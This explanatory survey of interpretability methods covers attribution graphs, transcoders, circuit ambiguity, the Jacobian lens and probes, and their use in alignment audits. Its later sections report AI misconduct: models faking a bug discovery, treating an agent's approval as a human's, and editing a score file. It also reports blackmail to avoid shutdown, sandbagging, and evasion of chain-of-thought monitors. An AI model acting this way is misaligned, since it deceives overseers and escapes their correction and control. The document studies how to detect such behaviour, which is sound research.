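The simplest test is to run the replacement model without error terms and check whether it predicts the same next token as the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that the two models' predictions matched about 50% of the time with the largest transcoder for their 18-layer model. They used short passages from a public collection of text and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes easy tokens, such as the end of a common phrase, which almost any approximation would get right, so agreement could be higher on unfiltered text. Excluding the original model's wrong predictions may raise the measured agreement, since its top choice is probably harder to match when its prediction is uncertain.

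Errors grow from layer to layer partly because the transcoder was trained on the original model's activations. In the replacement model, each layer receives the output of earlier approximations, which the training data did not include.

The local replacement model removes the disagreement on one prompt by adding error terms. To see what this leaves open, let $y(x)$ be the true output of an MLP layer, $\hat{y}(x)$ the transcoder's reconstruction and $e(x) = y(x) - \hat{y}(x)$ the error. The local model fixes the error at its value for the original input, $x_0$. If an intervention changes the layer's input by $d$, the local model is wrong by

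$$y(x_0 + d) - \left[\hat{y}(x_0 + d) + e(x_0)\right] = e(x_0 + d) - e(x_0)$$

This is zero when $d = 0$, whatever the transcoder has learned. For other values of $d$, it depends on how fast the transcoder's error changes, not on how large the error is. A transcoder with small errors can therefore still wrongly predict the effects of interventions.

### Error nodes and silent features

Large errors cause a different problem, because a path that leads back to an error node ends there. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware that searches for passwords, and disguises the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refuses, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show what activated the features for refusal. The transcoder probably does badly here because the text is so unusual, and unusual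 prompts are often the ones that safety researchers most want to explain.

The problem extends beyond disguised requests. In their joint report from five organisations, Lindsey and colleagues say that many cases have too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

By default, the graph also omits inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the question is about someone the model knows. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues addressed this by pairing prompts about a known person, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an unknown one, such as "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt from each pair. This method requires a good guess about which prompts to compare.

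### Why did the model look there?

Frozen attention patterns leave a larger gap. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this gap made their graphs essentially useless.

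An extension from July 2025 fills part of it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that an attention head scores each pair of positions before it turns the scores into attention weights. The score is a product of two vectors from the residual stream, one at the position that is looking (the query) and one at the position it may look at (the key). If we write both vectors as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

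$$\mathrm{score} = x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a'_j\, \left(v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v'_j\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of feature $i$ at the query, $a'_j$ and $v'_j$ are the same for feature $j$ at the key, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's fixed matrix. For example, if a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3, and their fixed product is 0.5, the pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, to know which heads' scores to examine.

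For "Aunt Sally", one set of heads copies the information "the last word was Aunt" to the word "Sally". The important heads, which come later, attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from those later heads' input at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and suggested generic names for aunts. They had to do this in 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, so they suspect that other heads compensate when one stops attending.

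The extension also confirmed an earlier guess about multiple-choice questions. In a question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku attended to the option with "correct answer" features, and moving these features to another option changed its answer. Kamath and colleagues couldn't find out how Haiku computes the "correct answer" features, because error nodes hide the inputs that come from other tokens.

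In a third case, Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow. One group of attention heads attends from "yellow" to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they don't. Contrary to what the researchers expected, the model doesn't seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads' attention changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

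Kamath and colleagues built the new graphs with sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, to keep the number of paths through several heads from exploding. As a result, the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the exact prompt. The method also explains attention scores better than the attention itself, because positions compete for attention and a head may attend to one word only because another scored badly. Researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

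### What happens when researchers disturb both models?

The error terms guarantee that the graph agrees with the model on the original prompt, so a test has to change something. Ameisen and colleagues tried this at several levels of detail.

In a case study of 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 left the size paths mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. This has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The separate paths seem real, but the graph doesn't predict the exact result.

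The team also tested whether one feature's influence on another in the graph predicts its effect in the original model. They removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between influence and measured change was 0.72, which is good enough to choose which features to study first. But the test ignores the sign of each effect, so it can't show whether the graph correctly separates features that excite others from features that inhibit them.

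The most demanding test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same small change in both models and compared the effects at each later layer. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 0.36 whatever the sizes of the effects, so most of the early mismatch is probably in direction. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers. The sizes of the effects sometimes diverged catastrophically, and more so with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect the frozen normalisation steps are responsible, because in the original model these steps rescale a vector that has grown too large.

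Interventions in the case studies succeed despite the poor results over many layers partly because the case studies use a less strict test. They change whole supernodes, look mainly at whether later nodes go up or down, and use the range of layers with the largest effect. Researchers often have to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value to change the output at all, which suggests that the named features account for only part of the mechanism. The test of the whole model also froze attention in both models, so it doesn't measure any mismatch that attention causes.

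### The right output by another route

A transcoder could match every output in its training data and still compute those outputs differently from the model. A note on toy models in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread demonstrates this with the absolute value function and repeated data. The invented example below shows how repetition can cause this.

Suppose a layer outputs the absolute values of three inputs. It can do this with two ReLU neurons per input, one for positive and one for negative values, so three neurons are active at a time. Suppose also that the input (3, −2, 5) is very common in the training data. A transcoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by learning one feature that is active only near this input and writes (3, 2, 5). The output is correct, and the graph is simpler because it has one node instead of three. But if the third input drops from 5 to 4, the true output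 becomes (3, 2, 4), while the transcoder's one feature can only scale all three outputs together. If the feature weakens by 10%, the transcoder outputs (2.7, 1.8, 4.5).

The same note explains that the divergence is limited because a transcoder has to reproduce the model's activations after every layer, with only one nonlinear step each time. Similarly, two sorting programs with identical memory after every step would probably be the same program.

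Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom because a feature can write to many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small Boolean model whose true computation is known, and reports that the transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. For example, suppose a model takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 1 or −1, and multiplies them in two stages, first $ab$ and $cd$, then $ab \times cd$. A cross-layer transcoder could have 16 features in the first layer, one for each combination of inputs, with each feature writing the correct values to both layers. This solution would be very sparse because only one feature would be active at a time, but the graph would run straight from the inputs to the answer and omit the second stage.

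Graphs of real models don't always lose intermediate steps this way. The graphs for Haiku and Gemma-2-2B contain "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin". But the Gemma graph also has paths straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", and it takes an intervention to tell whether such a shortcut exists in the model. If a graph from a cross-layer transcoder shows no intermediate step, that is poor evidence that the model doesn't use one.

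Attribution graphs of addition may not match how a real model adds. Kantamneni and colleagues, cited by Lindsey and colleagues, present evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. The graphs instead show "lookup table" features, such as one for numbers ending in 6 plus numbers ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as largely compatible, but concede that transcoder features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation.

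One proposed remedy is to compare the Jacobians (the matrices of derivatives) of the layer and the transcoder, as well as their outputs. In the absolute-value example, the layer's three outputs can change independently, while a single transcoder feature can only change them in a fixed ratio, so their Jacobians differ. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes training that penalises such differences. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the Jacobian to test existing transcoders for Gemma, and reports that many of their features are effectively neurons from the original model. Those features do correspond to something in the model, but this also weakens the case for training a transcoder to find them.

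Transcoders still do better than sparse autoencoders, the main alternative, when researchers know the true answer. The model in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) is built so that each MLP layer outputs a sum of a few known vectors. The average cosine similarity to these true vectors was about 53% higher for a transcoder's vectors than for a sparse autoencoder's.

### Two circuits for one function

This section has so far assumed that there is one true mechanism, which a graph might miss. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the usual tests are enough to single out one explanation. They borrow the statistical term "identifiable", which means that the data and assumptions allow only one answer.

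The XOR function outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An invented network computes it with four neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

Its output is $\tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 - 2h_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_3 + h_4)$, and we read any value above 0.25 as "true".

| $a$, $b$ | Only $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Only $h_3$ and $h_4$ | Full network |
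|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair of neurons gives the right answer for every input. One researcher could publish the first pair as the circuit and explain that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". Another could publish the second pair and explain that it checks for "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". Both circuits would score perfectly on a test that only measures whether the circuit reproduces the network's answers.

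Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and tried every possible circuit. They found 85 that made no mistakes, and on average there were 536 consistent ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that respond to interventions as each algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

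No network had exactly one explanation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. The number fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several functions at once, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. These counts exaggerate the number of different algorithms, because the researchers counted the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations.

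One response is that we don't need a unique explanation. A circuit is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network, even if another circuit does so equally well. This works for someone who wants to edit a model's behaviour, but is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal, because the competing explanations may imply different behaviour in new situations.

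Another response is to set stricter criteria for a circuit. For example, researchers can remove the circuit and check what the rest of the network still computes. The example network above still computes XOR without $h_1$ and $h_2$, so that pair is only part of the explanation. This test helps more than choosing the smallest circuit, since both circuits in the example have two neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria of this kind, along with testing each explanation in several independent ways. They also consider the possibility that some ambiguity will always remain, as in physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics make the same predictions from different basic quantities.

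### Does the ambiguity matter in language models?

The toy networks may be unrepresentative, but researchers have found similar ambiguity in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and repeated each extraction three times.

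The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but circuits for one group of tokens worked about as well for the others. In all models except the smallest, the edges that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated extractions for the same group gave different circuits that did the same job, so the different edges did not by themselves show that the models had specialised mechanisms. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

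This ambiguity is fairly reassuring because the different graphs describe the same computation, but that may not be true in general. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also finds that different reasonable choices of analysis produce different circuits, but reports that these circuits aren't functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

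Attribution graphs have a similar problem. The calculation produces one graph for a given transcoder, prompt and set of thresholds, but researchers could have trained many different transcoders. The chain of seven Copenhagen features that shrank to a single layer shows how much this choice can change the graph. The graph also varies with how people group features into supernodes.

### Benchmarks and the choice of test

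A shared benchmark at least lets researchers compare methods on the same terms. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) provides one with four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding circuits, the components and connections that matter for a task. Each method produces circuits of several sizes, and its score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. Methods that estimate each connection's effect, or that learn which connections to keep, did best.

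The other part tests whether a method can find a given variable in the model's activations, so that changing it there has the expected effect on behaviour. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses examples of the variable to learn where the model represents it. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. This result counts against learned features, but the test favours methods that are trained to find a specific variable, while people use autoencoders and transcoders partly to find things they didn't expect.

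*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark. Makou and colleagues similarly recommend repeating the extraction and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. A high score still doesn't mean that a method has found the only valid circuit, since both XOR circuits above would get a perfect score for reproducing the network's answers.

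The scores also depend on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. They can set a component to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. If a neuron's value always lies between 9 and 11, setting it to zero puts the model in a state that never normally occurs, while setting it to 10 changes almost nothing. The neuron would look essential in the first test and irrelevant in the second. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues, who found that seemingly insignificant changes of this sort greatly changed faithfulness scores. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

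Many studies also keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component, even those that aren't part of the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections. A published circuit's good score might therefore come mostly from connections that its diagram doesn't show.

### From one chosen prompt to others

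Most published attribution graphs are examples that researchers selected. Ameisen and colleagues calculated their average scores from 260 random passages, but their case studies concentrated on prompts where attention wasn't central to the computation. The case studies therefore show what the method can find under favourable conditions, but we can't use them to estimate how often it succeeds. Ameisen and colleagues also left features they considered necessary but boring, such as "this is a maths problem", out of their simplified diagrams. They didn't measure how much of the behaviour the remaining nodes explain, so we can't assume that a diagram explains it well because the pruned graph has a good replacement score.

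The same mechanism may involve different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found that each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of them. Features were more specialised in larger transcoders. Two graphs can therefore have no late features in common even if a person would give their supernodes the same label.

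Reading the connections between features directly, without any prompt, has the same difficulty. Another note on the Transformer Circuits Thread measured how individual connections affect a model's training loss and found both helpful and harmful connections at every strength. A researcher who keeps only the strongest connections may therefore discard important ones and keep interference.

The more practical solution is to use a graph to form a hypothesis and then test it on many prompts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* did this for the choice between "a" and "an". It selected planning features by a fixed rule, intervened on them across the dataset and compared them with random features. A single graph could not have shown whether the hypothesis about "accountant" also held for the other professions.

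### Questions to ask of a published graph

- How did the researchers choose the prompt, and how many others did they try?
- How much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes, after pruning and in the part of the graph that supports the main claim?
- Does the claim depend on where the model directed its attention? If so, did the researchers trace the attention scores?
- Did they intervene on the original model, and did the effects go beyond the next node, where frozen attention almost guarantees success?
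- How strong was the intervention, who chose the layers, and did random features of the same strength have a similar effect?
- Does the model still behave the same way when the researchers remove the circuit and leave everything else in place?
- Does the result survive a different transcoder, random seed or type of ablation?
- Did the researchers use the graph to predict behaviour on new prompts, and did they report the predictions that failed?

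## When is a graph more useful than other interpretability methods?

An attribution graph is worth considering for working out how several concepts combined to produce an output. It requires a trained transcoder, up to two hours of labelling and a series of interventions to check the result, which is more work than many questions justify. To block requests for malware, for example, a company may need only a probe.

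Alternatives to graphs include probes, steering, reading the model's written reasoning and testing its behaviour. Others, called activation-to-text methods, translate an activation into ordinary sentences. Researchers can copy the activation into a prompt that asks the model to describe it, or train a second model, an activation oracle, to answer questions about it. They can also train a natural-language autoencoder, in which one model describes the activation and another tries to rebuild it from the description. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, warn that such descriptions can contain invented details. The two models in an autoencoder train together, so the second can learn to use details the first invented. Their own method, the Jacobian lens, returns only a ranked list of words.

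| Method | Needs | Returns | Evidence about causes | Cost | Plans and goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | A transcoder and one prompt | Weighted paths to one output token | For the replacement model; the original needs interventions | High | Which concepts led to a word, and by what route |
| Probe | Activations with labels | A score for one chosen property | None by itself | Low | Whether a suspected plan or goal is decodable |
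| Steering | A known direction or feature | A change in behaviour | Yes, for the total effect | Low | Whether a suspected plan or goal affects actions |
| Jacobian lens | The model and up to 1,000 texts | A ranked list of words | Average effects only; a given prompt needs a swap | Low after one calculation | Unwritten words for plans and motives |
| Activation-to-text | Usually an extra trained model | Sentences | None by itself | High | Fuller descriptions, possibly invented |
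| Written reasoning | The text | A stated argument | None without resampling | Very low | Stated plans and goals |
| Behavioural tests | Many runs in varied situations | How often the agent does something | Yes, for the effect of the situation | Varies | Which goals fit the behaviour |

### How the Jacobian lens works

The lens shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix directly to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This works well in late layers but poorly in earlier ones, because the model represents the same concept differently at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues correct for the difference with a matrix of average derivatives for each layer $\ell$:

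$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at position $t$ affects the final layer at position $t'$. The average covers all positions $t$, all $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 texts. $W_U$ is the output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

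Averaging over many texts keeps the lens from confusing a concept with its use on one prompt. In a question about how many legs a spider has, a stronger "spider" signal raises the score of "8". In another text it might raise the score of "web". These particular effects mostly average out, leaving a tendency to output "spider", which lets the lens identify the concept. An attribution graph can show what the concept contributed on a single prompt, because its edges come from derivatives for that prompt.

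The preparation takes one backward pass per text for each dimension of the residual stream. For a model with 4,000 dimensions, 1,000 texts would need four million passes, though the researchers run them in batches. But the method needs no training, and ten texts were enough to beat the logit lens at finding known intermediate concepts. After the preparation, each readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer, and the labels come from the vocabulary. The team released its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

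### From spider to ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it does appear in the lens in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchange the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the residual stream and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose an activation contains 5 units of the spider direction $v_s$ and 1 unit of the ant direction $v_a$ (invented numbers). The swap is then

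$$h \leftarrow h - 4v_s + 4v_a$$

After they made this swap at every token position, the model's top answer was "6".

They repeated the test on 50 questions with an unstated middle step. The swap produced the answer that fits the new middle step in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The ant direction might already contain some "6", in which case the swap would simply insert the answer. To check this, the team also swapped the answers. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model still had to work out the answer from the middle step.

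Another experiment gives a reason to be careful with probes, since most of what a probe picks up may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. The researchers found a probe direction for each middle step by averaging activations, without using the lens, then split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder worked on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the lens part at its original value.

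The swaps work better for some concepts than for others. Changing one country to another in questions about capitals, languages and similar facts succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, but similar swaps of number words in questions about numbers failed in all 48. The model may process small numbers in a form that the lens doesn't pick up, or outside the set of representations it can name.

A transcoder graph also finds the middle step in questions of this kind. The lens finds it without a transcoder or any labelling, so it is the better first choice if the researcher only wants to know the middle step. But the lens doesn't show how the words "spins webs" led to "spider".

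### One task, several methods

Rhyming couplets allow a more direct comparison. Sonnet 4.5 follows "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens lists "fight". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so changing the planned word also changed the word before it. The couplet study with attribution graphs found the same kind of effect, but this experiment needed no transcoder.

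The graphs for the "rabbit" couplet also traced how the model arrived at the planned word and how that word shaped the rest of the line. For the soldier couplet, we know only that "fight" was present early and that replacing it changed the line. The model may have chosen "morning" to prepare for "light", or the "light" direction may promote words that often go with it. A graph of the word "morning" would show the possible routes, which researchers could then block one at a time. A sound such as "-ight" is also hard to find with the lens unless it is a token in the vocabulary.

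The team also had a language model act as an automated investigator and assess four claims about how Claude Opus 4.6 had planned its version of the original "rabbit" couplet. The investigator did about as well with word lists from the lens as with sentences from a natural-language autoencoder. This is a good result for the lens, because the researchers had used the autoencoder to establish the correct answers.

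In two of the six transcripts, the investigator did much worse with the lens. In one, Opus was given a function that rewards even numbers, then a user's request for a random odd number, and it answered 42. The investigator scored 10 out of 10 on the claims about this transcript with sentences from the autoencoder, but 4.5 with the lens. One claim was about whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected a test. The lens listed only words like "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator considered too ambiguous. Unlike a list of words, a sentence can state who wants what, though it may be wrong.

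### What a list of words leaves out

The lens also doesn't show how the concepts it lists depend on one another. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it lists 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. To see how the model gets from one number to the next, Gurnee and colleagues built an attribution graph with lens directions as nodes. This kind of graph needs no transcoder, and its nodes are already labelled. In the graph, 42 receives input from 21 and from the word "doubled", so the model seems to combine "times" and "2" into a single operation.

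Swaps supported this reading. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 also gave 70, but replacing 21 with 63 gave 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect of 63 therefore depended on its place in the calculation. From the list alone, a reader could have guessed that 21, 42 and 49 mattered, but not what the model did with each.

This graph takes less work to build than one made with transcoders, but it is far less complete. Most of the influence on the output passed through nodes that stand for whatever the lens couldn't label, and the published diagram shows only a selected part of the graph. The first addition is missing, since the 21 appears with no input from the 4. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had practically no effect on the answer.

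Much of a model's processing may be invisible to the lens. At any layer, lens directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read text with lines of a fixed width. When asked for the width of a line, it answered 46, and a swap that replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When the model continued the text instead, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens listed no numbers and the same swap didn't move the line break. The model had the information in both cases but used a different representation for the routine task. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour could bypass the lens in the same way.

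The lens is also limited to single tokens, so "blackmail" appears only as its first token, "black", and "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The team made directions for about 12,700 common words, including words of several tokens, by averaging activations from passages that each word would naturally complete. This method finds "blackmail", but it takes a few hundred forward passes per word and sometimes lists the final answer where the original lens would list an intermediate step.

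### What do developers use before release?

The system card published with Claude Opus 4.6 describes how Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools in the model's alignment assessment. At least one pre-release assessment has therefore included graphs alongside methods that give quicker answers.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to transcripts from the same examination. In one, Opus had to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, failed, and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course. It then listed "fake" at the verb "add", before any word about deception appeared in the model's text. In another, Opus had a second agent approve its action and then treated the approval as if it came from a person. The lens listed "fake" and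 "fraud" while Opus wrote the message. These readings fit the behaviour well, but the researchers already knew the transcripts contained misconduct. They also say the lens sometimes lists words they can't make sense of, and they haven't measured how often.

According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, Anthropic studied a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, by training a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic found features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", among others, and used gradients to identify which features influenced the output. This resembles the first step of building an attribution graph, but it doesn't trace how the features influenced one another.

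Anthropic also used a probe to check whether Mythos recognised that it was being tested. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Mythos recognised this 8–17% of the time. The same post says one reason not to train a model against such a probe is that training may move the concept to a direction the probe doesn't measure.

The lens can do a similar job. Gurnee and colleagues used it to calculate a test-awareness score by comparing two words, "fictional" and "simulation", with a hundred unrelated words. On audit transcripts of Opus 4.6, the score predicted a natural-language autoencoder's labels with an AUROC of 85, where 50 is chance. Those labels may also be wrong, so the AUROC measures agreement between the two methods rather than accuracy.

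OpenAI also uses simple readouts while its models are in service. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read activations to detect cyber abuse. For questions about goals, it relies a good deal on behavioural tests. One gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI also acknowledges in Astra's system card that awareness of being tested limits what its alignment evaluations can show.

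### Google DeepMind's case for simpler methods

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built from sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and it reduced its work on autoencoders. In December, Neel Nanda and other team members explained the team's broader shift away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They recommended starting from a concrete safety problem, trying the simplest method first, and measuring progress on tasks where success is easy to check. Astral Codex Ten similarly reports that maps of features have generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

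Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the more ambitious aim that same month. He argued that knowing a model's mechanism helps most when several explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might with a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. He also thinks a detailed understanding is more likely to carry over to future systems.

The March result is good evidence about detection but weaker evidence about explanation. In detection, researchers have labelled examples of what they want to find, and a probe can use any signal that correlates with the label. A graph's extra detail helps there only when it improves the prediction, as it did when graph statistics beat probes at finding arithmetic mistakes. A probe is least useful for the kind of question Gao's first argument describes, because researchers have no labelled examples of a goal they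 haven't identified. But that argument assumes researchers can tell which mechanism is the right one, and the competing circuits found in small networks show that this can be difficult even with full access to the weights.

For most practical work, Google DeepMind's order of trying simple methods before graphs makes sense, because a simple method takes little effort and, if it fails, the failure shows what a graph would need to explain.

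### What if the written reasoning becomes less reliable?

Written reasoning is the easiest evidence to obtain about an agent's plans. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes it as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra's monitorability decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the system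 card calls the decrease "substantial".

These tests show how well Astra can hide its reasoning when told to, but they don't measure how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. The company still concludes that the results make it more important to develop ways of auditing models that don't rely only on the chain of thought.

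Astra's design may add to the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses recurrent depth, in which activations pass through the same layers repeatedly before the model outputs a token. Part of the reasoning then happens without words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said that the first report of this had caused undue alarm and that OpenAI had limited the use of the technique.

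Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a range of layers while Sonnet 4.5 solved school maths problems. The model's performance fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the text held results that the activations would otherwise have had to carry. If a model writes down less of its reasoning, more of it has to be in the activations, where only internal methods can find it.

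This makes internal evidence more valuable but no easier to get. A graph of a model with recurrent depth would need separate nodes for each pass through the repeated layers, so more passes would make the graph larger.

### Is this agent pursuing another goal?

In another transcript from the Opus 4.6 examination, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that stored it. Suppose a company finds that its coding agent has done this several times. The agent may be pursuing a high recorded score for its own sake, misunderstanding the task, or covering up a failure.

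The company should start with behavioural tests, because they are direct and don't require access to activations. It can tell the agent that only real improvements count or that a program will recalculate the score anyway, or it can make the file read-only. If a clearer instruction stops the edits, a misunderstanding is the most likely explanation. If the agent looks for a way around the file permissions, the first explanation becomes more plausible. Arghal and colleagues' experiment with the useless key was a test of this kind.

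An agent may behave well in a test only because it recognises that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive over an affair to prevent its shutdown. It didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After they removed lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the share of runs in which the model stated that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. In most of the other runs it still declined for ethical reasons, so test awareness was only one cause of its good behaviour.

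The next step is to read the agent's written reasoning around each edit. A sentence such as "the tests only check this file" would suggest a motive, and resampling could show whether the decision depended on that sentence. If the text contains no motive, the lens can be used to look for one that the model didn't write down. In the Opus transcript, the lens listed "manipulation" while the model typed the false values, and "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided to make the edit.

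The company should compare these readings with those from runs in which the agent worked honestly, and with those from an earlier version of the model. In Marks and colleagues' model with the hidden objective, the lens listed "reward" and "bias" even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?", but it listed neither word for a version without that objective.

A suspicious word in the lens doesn't prove that the model has a goal. Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained in stages to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" already appeared in the lens after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. The company would therefore have to suppress the suspected concept, repeat the behavioural tests, and compare the results with those from suppressing unrelated directions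 equally strongly. If suppressing the concept changes the behaviour more, the company can use a probe for it to search the agent's other transcripts with little compute.

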